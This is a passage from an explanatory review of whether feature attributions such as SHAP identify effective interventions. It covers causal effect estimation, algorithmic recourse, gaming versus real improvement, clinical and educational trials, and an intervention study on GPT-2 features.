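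At the school with the library, two more hours of tutoring have a CATE of 2 for every student, and two more library visits have a CATE of 0. Suppose either takes up free time that a student values at 1 exam point. Tutoring then has a net value of +1 and library visits have a net value of −1, so both the first student and the classmate should choose tutoring, whereas under the attribution-based recipe the classmate would have chosen library visits.

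Nobody can observe an effect in one person, because the same student can't both have the tutoring and go without it. Analysts instead compare similar people, as Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, explain for an experiment on reminders. With $T = 1$ for people who got the action and $T = 0$ for the rest,

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid T = 1, X = x\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid T = 0, X = x\,]$$

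This equation holds only under certain assumptions:

- The action is well defined. "Two hours a week with a tutor" qualifies, but "more motivation" doesn't, because different ways of motivating a student could have different effects.
- There is no unmeasured confounding. Among students with the same recorded characteristics, those who got tutoring would have done as well without it, on average, as those who didn't get it. Assigning the tutoring at random ensures this.
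- There is overlap, meaning that every kind of student includes some who got the action and some who didn't.
- One person's action doesn't affect another person's outcome, or else the analysis allows for it.

Library visits fail on confounding, and they would fail on overlap if the school recorded motivation.

Athey and colleagues used data from two experiments covering over 53,000 students, so confounding wasn't a problem. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent reminders to randomly chosen students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then asked which students the university should contact if it could contact only some of them. They estimated CATEs with a causal forest, a set of decision trees that split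 people into groups by how much the treatment affects them, rather than by their outcomes.

A common alternative is to send the reminders to the students predicted to be least likely to apply, but this did very poorly. Those students needed help most, but a text message did little for them. The reminders worked better on students with a middling or high chance of applying. Athey and colleagues estimate that their preferred rule would get about 75% of the total benefit by contacting half the students.

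The causal forest did better than choosing at random, but its estimates were noisy, and a much simpler model beat it. That model predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. If the amount were 0.5, a reminder would raise a chance of 10% to about 15%, a chance of 50% to 62%, and a chance of 90% to 94%. The simple model works only if effects follow this pattern. The researchers could check this because they had an experiment, but a university with only old records would have had to guess.

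In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) makes the same argument for medicine, where doctors usually treat the patients at highest risk. Inoue and colleagues applied a causal forest to a large randomised trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Among patients with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points. Among patients predicted to benefit, the reduction was 9.36 points. Comparisons like this can overstate the benefit, because a group chosen for its high estimated effects will include people whose estimates are too high by chance. A fair test has to use patients whose data were not used to produce the estimates.

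Both studies use estimated effects to decide who should receive a single action. Choosing among several actions for one person requires the same kind of estimate for each action. Inoue suggests this for diabetes, where a doctor could compare the estimated effects of three classes of drug on a patient and prescribe the one with the best estimated effect.

### Who an action works for

Inoue illustrates a causal tree with a hypothetical treatment that reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 but increases them by 2 points among men with a systolic blood pressure below 140. If the treatment's cost and inconvenience are as bad as a 1-point increase in adverse events, a doctor should give it to the women but not the men.

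Here the treatment is the action. Sex, age and blood pressure are effect modifiers, characteristics that go with a larger or smaller effect. The distinction between action and modifier matters even when people can change the modifier. For example, reminders worked less well on students who weren't enrolled when the messages went out. Enrolling those students wouldn't necessarily make the reminders work better, because the students may differ from enrolled ones in other ways, such as whether they plan to return.

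An analyst can run SHAP on a model that estimates $\tau(x)$ instead of one that predicts $Y$. The scores then explain why the estimated effect for this person is above or below average, so they help to show for whom an action works. They don't show what to change. Georgiades and Varnava, who call these scores Feature-CAS, compared them with ordinary SHAP scores on two sets of records:

| | American retirement savings | Pennsylvania re-employment bonus |
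|---|---|---|
| Action | Eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan | Being in the group offered a bonus |
| Outcome | Net financial assets | Length of unemployment |
| People | 9,915 | 5,099 |
| Top features for predicting the outcome | Income, having an individual retirement account, age | Under 35, Black, over 54 |
| Top features for explaining the effect | Income, age, education | Female, exactly one dependent, applying in an area of low unemployment |

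Having an individual retirement account ranked second for predicting people's assets but seventh for explaining how much eligibility for a 401(k) raised them. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people were unemployed but second for explaining the effect of the bonus. An official could use the latter ranking to decide whom to offer a bonus, but it would make no sense to advise a jobseeker to acquire a dependent.

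The effects behind these rankings are uncertain. For the most typical person in the Pennsylvania data, the main analysis estimated that the bonus shortened unemployment by about 7%. Five reruns with different random splits of the same data averaged about 14% and varied widely. Georgiades and Varnava's intervals for the feature scores leave out this source of error, so the order of the modifiers could be less stable than it looks.

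### Dividing credit among actions

The Causal Attribution Score (CAS) itself gives credit to actions. The analyst declares a set of actions, each with a baseline level and a target level, and the value function is the average outcome when the actions in a group $S$ are at their target levels and the others are at baseline:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a(S)) \mid X = x\,]$$

The Shapley formula divides the joint effect of all the actions into contributions $\phi_j$, one for each action. The score of action $j$ is $|\phi_j| / \sum_k |\phi_k|$, its share of the sum of the absolute contributions. If the actions don't interact, each contribution equals that action's CATE.

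Georgiades and Varnava published the equations for their simulation, so we can work out the scores for a simulated person with average characteristics:

| Actions carried out | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 |
| 2 only | 0.35 |
| 3 only | 0.55 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.55 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.15 |
| All three | 2.05 |

Actions 1 and 2 reinforce each other by 0.90, while 2 and 3 interfere with each other by 0.75. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two actions, so the contributions are 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 for action 1, 0.35 + 0.45 − 0.375 = 0.425 for action 2, and 0.55 − 0.375 = 0.175 for action 3. The scores are 0.707, 0.207 and 0.085.

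If a higher outcome is better and the actions are free, the best plan is to carry out actions 1 and 2 but not 3, even though action 3's positive contribution might suggest including it. Someone who could carry out only action 2 or only action 3 should choose 3, although it has the lower score. Because the scores use absolute values, a very harmful action could also rank first. Georgiades and Varnava warn that CAS is "an explanatory score, not an optimisation objective", and that anyone choosing an action must return to the signed effects.

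The simulation used a random forest to estimate the outcomes and measured how often each method found the top action, defined as the one with the largest true Shapley contribution in absolute terms. CAS found it in 80.3% of cases, compared with 77.5% for estimating each action's effect on its own and 76.2% for using the population's average effects. By this definition, the test measures how well each method recovers CAS's own notion of importance, and the best single action could be a different one. CAS estimated the contributions more accurately than the one-at-a-time method when actions interacted strongly, but this advantage disappeared when they didn't interact. The table of effects is more useful than the scores for choosing a plan, and the analyst has to estimate it anyway to compute the scores.

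### Following an action through a causal model

The table has only seven rows because there are three actions, each of which is either carried out or not. But a loan applicant could change several features by any amount, so few records will show what happened to similar people who made exactly the same change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) instead uses a causal model to predict the consequences. Its method, causal recourse, looks for the action that would lead to approval with the least effort, taking into account the action's effects on other features.

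Suppose that a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. An ordinary search for the nearest accepted input would suggest raising the balance by $5,000 or the salary by $25,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

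1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Saving 30% of $75,000 would give $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from something else.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. As a share of each feature's range, the raise is about half the size of a direct $5,000 addition to the balance.

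Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records, with a simple causal graph and linear relationships fitted to the data. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years. Causal recourse recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Among 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary recommendations took 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree.

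A causal model can also show that a recommendation would fail. Moving a rice paddy uphill might raise the predicted yield if nothing else changed, but the new site would be colder, and the prediction might not improve. The model separates features that can change from features that people can act on directly. A credit score can rise when someone saves more, but nobody can set it directly to a new value. Karimi and colleagues leave actions that directly change several features at once, such as a change of job, for later work.

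These calculations require the causal model's full equations and no hidden confounders. Even when both conditions are met, causal recourse only finds the easiest way to change the bank's decision, and the model doesn't have to include whether the applicant will repay the loan.

### Gaming and improvement

An action that changes the decision without improving the real outcome is known as gaming, and one that improves the outcome is known as improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate the difference with a hospital that admits only visitors who are probably free of Covid. A logistic regression model estimates the log odds of this as

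$$-4.3 + 3.7 \times \text{vaccinated} + 5.1 \times \text{no symptoms}$$

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted probability above 50%. In the invented data behind the model, vaccinated people are free of Covid and unvaccinated people have it, except that an unmeasured trait reverses this in 9% of people. Symptoms match infection in 95% of cases. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms could hide them with cough drops, at a cost of 0.1, or get vaccinated, at a cost of 0.5.

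| | Predicted probability of being free of Covid | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Hide the symptoms | 69% | 0.5% |
| Get vaccinated | 99% | 99.5% |

Both actions would get the visitor in, and causal recourse recommends the cough drops because they are cheaper. Hiding the symptoms does nothing about the infection. The last figure comes from the same three steps as in the loan example. The visitor is almost certainly infected and so almost certainly lacks the unusual trait, which means that vaccination would almost certainly have protected them. (The example makes vaccination far more effective than it really is.)

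Improvement-focused causal recourse, or ICR, changes the goal. It looks for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome sufficiently likely:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \gamma$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome after the action, $x$ describes the person before it, and $\gamma$ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Only vaccination meets this goal. If an analyst knows the causal graph but not the full equations, a second version of ICR uses the average effect among similar people, which in this example gives 91% instead of 99.5%. That version also assumes no hidden confounders.

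An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. König and colleagues require only the second, because otherwise a person could miss out on a cheap and effective action just because the model fails to recognise the improvement. They show that an accurate model will usually recognise it. If the model is still accurate after people act, its average prediction for them is at least $\gamma$. Predictions above the acceptance threshold $t$ can't exceed 1 and the others can't exceed $t$, so the share of people accepted must be at least

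$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $\gamma$ at 95% and a threshold of 50%, at least 90% of people who follow the advice will be accepted.

They compared ICR with causal recourse on four simulated populations. In the hiring simulation, an employer predicts whether applicants are skilled programmers from their experience, their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the data, skill affects some of the GitHub measures, but GitHub activity doesn't affect skill. These are the results for the versions that use the full causal model, with a target of 95%:

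| Population | Method | Outcome good afterwards | Accepted | Accepted by retrained models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Hiring | ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| All features are causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
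| All features are causes | ICR | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

Causal recourse recommended that job applicants polish their GitHub profiles, while ICR recommended a degree or more experience, which takes about 100 times the effort. An applicant who only wants the job might reasonably prefer the first suggestion. König and colleagues say gaming a model isn't always wrong, for instance when the model serves a morally questionable purpose. When every feature is a cause of the outcome, gaming is impossible, but causal recourse still produced a good outcome only about half the time because it aimed for a predicted probability just above 50%.

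ICR had the correct causal model in all these tests, and the researchers set the costs. The results confirm that ICR works as defined when its assumptions hold. They don't show how well it would work with a causal model that an employer had built from incomplete knowledge.

### When many people follow the advice

The retrained models in the table learned only from people who had not yet acted on any advice, but a real employer would also retrain on people who had. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that software can add daily activity to a GitHub profile automatically. If enough applicants use such software, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, the next model no longer relies on it, and advice to increase it stops working. A master's degree continues to predict skill because people become more skilled by earning one.

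They tested this in several simulated populations and in a model of first-year college grades fitted to real records. They made gaming take less effort than improving, then retrained each model on data that came one-third from people who had followed the advice. For college grades, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% after retraining if the advice came from causal recourse or a nearest-input search, but didn't change if it came from ICR.

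Advice to change a real cause can still fail in this way. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree and tend to be less able to work independently, so only 18% of them would be qualified after getting one. If they all get degrees and make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among graduates drops to 43%, and the retrained model rejects every graduate. The degree made these applicants more likely to be qualified, but not by enough. An ICR target above 18% would have ruled out the advice.

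Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model as well as the advice. They worry that borrowers will open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. They look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have responded to it. In tests on simulated loan applicants and Taiwanese credit card records, the stable model predicted better than one that ignored people's responses, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But when the simulated applicants responded very strongly, simple repeated retraining never settled on a stable model. The lender trains the model to predict accurately, and the advice is chosen to raise the predicted score, so people's outcomes improve only as far as that score depends on real causes of the outcome. The method also takes the causal graph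 as given.

We may always need causal knowledge of this kind. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider an employer that rewards contributions to open-source software. If contributing builds skill, the reward will produce better engineers, but if skilled people simply contribute more, it will produce only more contributions. The existing data can look the same in both cases, as with the two schools.

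They prove that a general method for designing decision rules that lead people to improve could also determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Suppose we know that two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We use the method to look for a rule that gets people to improve B when they can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists, provided that some change in A would improve B. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so no such rule exists. Whether the method finds a rule therefore tells us the direction of the arrow, which we generally can't determine from observational data. A particular rule can still work by luck, but a method that works reliably needs causal information.

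A good rule can use consequences of the outcome as well as its causes. Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a consequence can lead to improvement if the easiest way to change it involves changing a cause. An exam mark is a consequence of what a student knows, but when cheating is difficult, rewarding high marks gets students to study.

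## What has been observed when interventions suggested by attributions were carried out?

Most tests of attribution-based advice are done on a computer, with altered inputs or simulated people. A few groups have given the advice to real people and measured the results. The longest-running of these efforts is about blood pressure.

### Six people and an email

*Using Wearables and Machine Learning to Enable Personalized Lifestyle Recommendations* (Chiang, Wong and Dey, 2021) describes a study at the University of California, San Diego, of people with slightly raised blood pressure who weren't taking medication for it. Each participant wore a smartwatch for 90 days and measured their blood pressure at home, ideally twice a day. Of the 36 people who agreed to take part, 25 stayed and collected enough data to be included, and 13 of those had good enough watch data for a personal model.

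The researchers trained a separate random forest for each of the 13 people, using only that person's records. The inputs included steps, walking speed, sleep and heart rate over the previous one to three days, along with a forecast based on earlier blood pressure readings. The researchers scored each feature's importance for each person by averaging the absolute Shapley values across that person's predictions. They excluded heart rate, the time of measurement and the forecast, because nobody can act on these directly, and based the advice on the three lifestyle factors with the highest scores.

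The researchers followed the usual procedure with one extra step. Averaging absolute values removes their sign, so the researchers plotted the scores against the feature's values to find the direction. For one man, heart rate ranked first and walking speed second. His higher walking speeds mostly went with lower predictions, so they advised him to walk faster.

A model built from one person's records avoids confounding by age, genes and anything else that stays the same for three months, but not by factors that vary from day to day. For example, someone might walk slowly on stressful days and have higher blood pressure because of the stress, in which case walking faster would not remove the stress.

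One month before the study ended, the researchers picked 6 of the 13 at random and emailed them a summary of their blood pressure, their top factors and advice written with a physician's help. The other 19 participants received no email. The table shows the average change from the first week to the last, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Systolic pressure is the highest pressure during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the lowest.

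| | 6 people with advice | 19 people without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average systolic pressure | −3.8 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Average diastolic pressure | −2.3 | −0.9 | 0.22 |
| Highest systolic pressure in the week | −10.5 | −3.3 | 0.07 |
| Highest diastolic pressure in the week | −8.8 | −2.5 | 0.05 |

All four differences favour the advice, but only the last reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05. One borderline result out of four is weak evidence, especially from six people.

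The comparison group also makes the result harder to interpret. Only 7 of its 19 members came from the random draw. Chiang and colleagues added the other 12, who had worn the watch too little for a personal model but had enough blood pressure readings to be included. People who don't wear a watch regularly may also put less effort into their health, which would make the advice look more effective than it was.

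Another problem is that the change from the first week to the last includes two months before anyone received advice. The researchers partly addressed this by fitting trend lines before and after the email. In five of the six people, blood pressure started to fall or fell faster after the email, while the comparison group's trend was fairly flat over the last 30 days.

Even if the email worked, that wouldn't show that using SHAP to choose the suggestions helped. The email combined a reminder about blood pressure, charts of the person's own data and some healthy suggestions, and nobody received the same email with different suggestions. For the two people whose results the paper shows in detail, the SHAP rankings also largely matched simple correlations with blood pressure, so a much simpler calculation might have produced similar advice.

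### 141 patients without a control group

*The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention* (Leitner, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger, fully automated programme from the same laboratory. Participants wore a Fitbit or an Apple Watch, measured their blood pressure at home and answered daily questions about stress, mood and diet. The software again trained a model for each person, and it sent a weekly recommendation about the lifestyle factor that the model associated most strongly with that person's blood pressure. The paper cites an earlier study for the details of the ranking.

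The trial began with 141 people, of whom 128 completed 12 weeks and 102 completed 24 weeks. Average systolic pressure fell by 5.6 mm Hg at 12 weeks and by 8.1 mm Hg at 24 weeks (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 10.1). A fall of this size would matter if the programme caused it. Leitner and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 randomised trials in which a 5 mm Hg reduction lowered the risk of major cardiovascular events by 10%. But everyone in their trial received the programme, so there is no way to tell how much blood pressure would have fallen without it.

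One reason to expect some fall anyway is regression to the mean. Blood pressure goes up and down, so people who have a high average in one particular week will tend to have a lower one later, whatever they do. The results at 24 weeks fit this pattern in part:

| Blood pressure in the first week | People | Change in systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled (below 130/80) | 28 | −3.9 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 37 | −5.2 |
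| Stage 2 hypertension (140/90 or higher) | 37 | −14.2 |

The fall of 14.2 is probably the least reliable figure, because the same first-week readings determined who was in this group and served as their baseline. But regression to the mean can't explain the whole table, because it should have raised the controlled group's blood pressure, which also fell. Something else was lowering blood pressure. Possible causes are the advice, the extra attention, getting used to the cuff, and medication. At the start, 84% of participants were taking blood pressure drugs, and Leitner and colleagues acknowledge that some may have begun shortly before enrolling.

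The 39 people who left before week 24 could bias the result in either direction. If people tended to leave when the programme wasn't helping, the result would overstate the benefit. But some left because their blood pressure had reached a healthy level. As a rough check, assuming that none of the 39 improved gives an average fall of about 5.9 mm Hg across everyone who started, instead of 8.1.

None of this tests whether the model ranked the factors correctly. Physicians helped write every recommendation to agree with clinical guidelines, and earlier studies had already shown that more steps, better sleep, less stress and less salt can lower blood pressure. This is a sensible way to protect patients from a bad ranking, but it also means that a patient could benefit from following a recommendation even if the ranking was wrong. Participants received an average of 9.4 different recommendations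 out of a possible 37 and reported following 64% of all the advice they were sent, so many of them tried several different recommendations.

A trial with a control group can find a much smaller effect. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, a review, describes a randomised trial by Persell and colleagues of another AI coaching app, in 333 adults with uncontrolled hypertension. The control group got a tracking app and a home blood pressure monitor. After six months, systolic pressure was only 2.0 mm Hg lower in the coaching group than in the control group, and the confidence interval included zero. This suggests that a coaching app may add little to home monitoring. The app uses proprietary algorithms and may not involve attributions at all, so the trial is not evidence for or against attribution rankings.

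Personal models have also guided treatment for depression. Neuroscience News' *Machine Learning Doubles Depression Remission Rate* describes a coaching programme based on how each person's habits predict low mood. The remission rate was 55%, but depression often goes away on its own. Testing whether the personal plans helped would require a comparison with a randomised group given equally intensive coaching but standard advice.

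No randomised trial of the San Diego programme seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, which reviews AI-assisted diet and lifestyle programmes for heart disease and hypertension, finds mostly engineering prototypes and studies without a control group. An independent trial would be especially useful because, according to HealthDay's *AI Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management*, several of the 2024 trial's authors co-founded a company that has licensed the technology.

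### Attribution-chosen against randomly chosen advice

To test whether the ranking helps, a trial would have to vary only the choice of advice. Everyone would wear the devices for a few weeks and get a personal model. The researchers would then randomly assign people to two groups. One group would receive the recommendation for their top-ranked factor, and the other would receive one drawn at random from the same menu, leaving out anything the person couldn't do. Both groups would get the same number of messages with the same encouragement, and nobody would know which group they were in. Any difference in blood pressure beyond chance would then come from the choice of advice.

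Two more groups would make the result more useful. People in one would only monitor their blood pressure, which would show whether either kind of advice was better than none. People in the other would get the suitable recommendation that had worked best on average in earlier trials. This is closer than random advice to what a good doctor would do without a personal model, so it would be a harder test for the attributions.

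A trial comparing attribution-chosen advice with random advice would probably have to be large. In the 2024 trial, the change in systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 10.1 mm Hg. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting an extra 5 mm Hg reduction from attribution-chosen advice would require about 65 people per group. Detecting an extra 2 mm Hg reduction would require about 400 per group, before allowing for dropouts. The smaller difference seems more realistic because every available recommendation is likely to help at least a little.

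Because the programme sends weekly messages, it could be tested with fewer participants. Each week, the software could decide at random whether to follow the ranking or pick another recommendation, so that every person would provide data on both kinds of advice. The effects of one week's advice might carry over into the next, which would make the analysis harder. But the random choices would let researchers estimate the effects of individual recommendations and compare them with the rankings. This comparison would fit into the randomised trial that Leitner and colleagues propose, which would test several versions of their programme, including different content.

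The closest existing trial is in education. *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students* reports on 73 people who studied introductory statistics in an online system. For 36 of them, the system used SHAP to find the features that most lowered the predicted learning outcome and then recommended actions based on those features. For the other 37, it chose recommendations using rules experts had set in advance. The two groups learned about equally well and made similar choices of topic.

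A school could produce SHAP advice without writing rules for every course, so the advice would be useful if it worked as well as the experts' rules. But with groups this small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is a big effect for a study tip. The trial also had no group that received random recommendations or no recommendations, so both kinds of advice may have helped equally, or neither may have made any difference.

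### Estimated effects in drug formulation

Since trials are slow and expensive, some researchers compare attributions with effects estimated from existing data, as Georgiades and Varnava did for pension plans and re-employment bonuses. *Mechanism-informed machine learning for interpretable drug release prediction and virtual formulation intervention* (Ghazwani, Alghazwani and Hani, 2026) did this for long-acting injections, in which a polymer slowly releases a drug into the body. The data contained 3,783 measurements of how much drug had been released, from 181 experiments with 43 combinations of drug and polymer. An XGBoost model predicted these amounts very accurately.

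Ghazwani and colleagues gave each feature three importance scores, based on its correlation with drug release, its average absolute SHAP value and its "causal effect". The correlation and SHAP scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.761, but the SHAP and causal scores were almost uncorrelated (0.021 in the abstract, −0.021 in the results table and the conclusion). They conclude that the best predictors of drug release may be quite different from the best variables to change.

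The conclusion is plausible, but this correlation is poor evidence for it. According to the paper's methods, the researchers estimated the effect of only one variable on drug release, time since the start of the experiment. They gave each other feature a causal score by changing it by one standard deviation and measuring how much it contributed to the estimated effect of time. The scores therefore describe the features as confounders. They don't show how drug release would change if a chemist changed the polymer or the dose, so SHAP could rank those options well or badly and still have a near-zero correlation with these scores.

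The estimated effect of time also depends on an assumed causal structure. The researchers used pharmaceutical knowledge to draw a graph with 29 arrows, then combined it with two graphs based on statistical associations, keeping the arrows found in at least two of the three. The combined graph has 100 arrows, so at least 71 come from associations alone. In the association graphs, an arrow's direction depends on which variable correlates more strongly with drug release. Four estimation methods all found, as expected, that more drug is released as time passes, but their estimates ranged from 0.186 to 0.379.

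In the SHAP ranking, time came first and the share of the drug already released after 24 hours came second. Both predict later release very well, but neither is something a chemist can put into a formulation. The early release is the first part of the outcome, and a chemist can only change it by changing something else.

Ghazwani and colleagues also used their model to test changes. In the best scenario, changing time, the polymer's composition and the drug's molecular weight raised the predicted release from 44% to 92%. Most of the increase came from time, which raised the prediction to 85% when changed alone. They did no laboratory experiments, and they recommend the method for choosing which experiments to run first.

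### Strengthening features inside a language model

Researchers can change any part of a neural network and measure the result directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP scores with the measured effects of interventions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. These are hard to interpret because each number tends to play a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, which had 32,768 entries in this study. Each direction is called a feature, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. The autoencoder can also turn features back into a list that the language model can use,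 so a researcher can strengthen or remove one feature and let the model continue from the altered list.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Run sentences from film reviews through the language model and record the features at the end of each sentence.
2. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a review is positive or negative. The researchers used a linear probe, which was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network, which was right 74% of the time.
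3. Compute SHAP values for the probe's predictions and average them over 2,000 other sentences.
4. Strengthen each of 116 features in the language model, one at a time, and measure how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

The SHAP scores explain the probe, but the intervention changes the language model. A feature can help the probe recognise positive reviews even if the language model doesn't use it to produce the next word, just as library visits predicted exam scores without affecting them.

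The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects.

| | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of SHAP score and size of effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| SHAP score and effect, both with their signs | −0.054 | −0.157 |

The correlations for size were weak but statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of tests, while the correlations with signs included were not significant. The scores therefore helped a little in finding features with large effects, but not in predicting whether strengthening a feature would make the model's next word more positive or more negative.

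When features were removed instead of strengthened, the effects did not correlate significantly with SHAP scores. But this test covered only 20 features, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

For the linear probe, the poor result for direction comes from averaging the SHAP values. Each value is the feature's weight times its distance from its average over 100 background sentences. Averaged over the 2,000 test sentences, this becomes the weight times the difference between the feature's test and background averages. Both samples were drawn at random from the same collection, so this difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of +2 that averages 0.30 in the test sentences and 0.32 in the background gets a score of 2 × (0.30 − 0.32) = −0.04, although strengthening it always raises the probe's prediction. The plain weights don't have this problem,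 and their correlation with the signed effects was 0.410.

Scores for single sentences avoid some of this averaging. For 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features one at a time and compared each effect with the feature's SHAP value for the same sentence. Among features active in the sentence, the average correlation for direction was weak, at 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the neural-network probe, but still better than the −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. For the size of the effect, the averaged scores did better with the neural-network probe, at 0.371 against 0.077 for the single-sentence scores.

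To check whether the test was too crude to detect a good explanation, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. In some pairs they deleted the only emotional word, and in others they added a short phrase such as "it was" followed by an emotional word. The language model's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. After an addition, SHAP usually ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones, with a score of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After a deletion, the score was only 0.52. The test can therefore detect a good match between scores and changes, at least when somebody adds a word. SHAP was much worse at finding what was missing, which could matter to someone looking for something to add.

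The study also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between attribution methods. With the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three correlated much less with the measured effects. An analyst who gets the same top feature from several methods may feel more confident about changing it, even though the methods can all be wrong in the same way.

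These results come from one task and one layer of a small, old model. They are still unusually direct evidence, because the researchers made each change in the model whose behaviour they wanted to predict, and no hidden confounder could influence which features they changed.

### A medical tool that disclaims causal meaning

Medical researchers are building tools that connect attributions to treatment. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for two conditions that can come before dementia. People with subjective cognitive decline feel that their memory or thinking is getting worse but score normally on tests. People with motoric cognitive risk syndrome have similar complaints and also walk slowly. The model uses brain scans, walking and memory tests, and biological markers to predict whether a person is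 normal, has one of these conditions, or will progress to more serious impairment.

The tool looks up a recommendation in a table, using the most likely class and the five features with the largest SHAP values. For example, if the probability of motoric cognitive risk syndrome is above 60% and walking speed is among the top features, it suggests aerobic exercise, strength exercise, and practice doing two tasks at once. A doctor can overrule the suggestion.

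Wang and colleagues state that the SHAP values don't have a causal meaning. They explain that a high score for walking speed means it helps the model tell risk levels apart, not that making someone walk faster would change their outcome. They use the ranking to identify features that people can change, and rely on clinical guidelines to justify acting on them. This is a reasonable defence of the individual recommendations, since exercise can be worthwhile even if slow walking is only a symptom. But the guidelines don't show that a patient will benefit more from advice about a highly ranked feature than from other advice the guidelines support.

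The ranking may not change the advice much. The published table has one row for each risk class, so a patient's class already determines most of the recommendation. Slow walking is also part of the definition of motoric cognitive risk syndrome. Walking speed will therefore tend to rank highly for patients with that diagnosis, and a doctor could recommend exercise from the diagnosis alone.

The tool's recommendations matched clinicians' decisions in 86.3% of past cases. This suggests that it can reproduce current practice, but does not show whether patients who follow the advice do better. Wang and colleagues call the tool a prototype. A study of 120 people, due to finish in the second quarter of 2027, will look at both uptake and outcomes. It can show that the SHAP ranking helped only if some of the patients receive guideline-based advice chosen without it.
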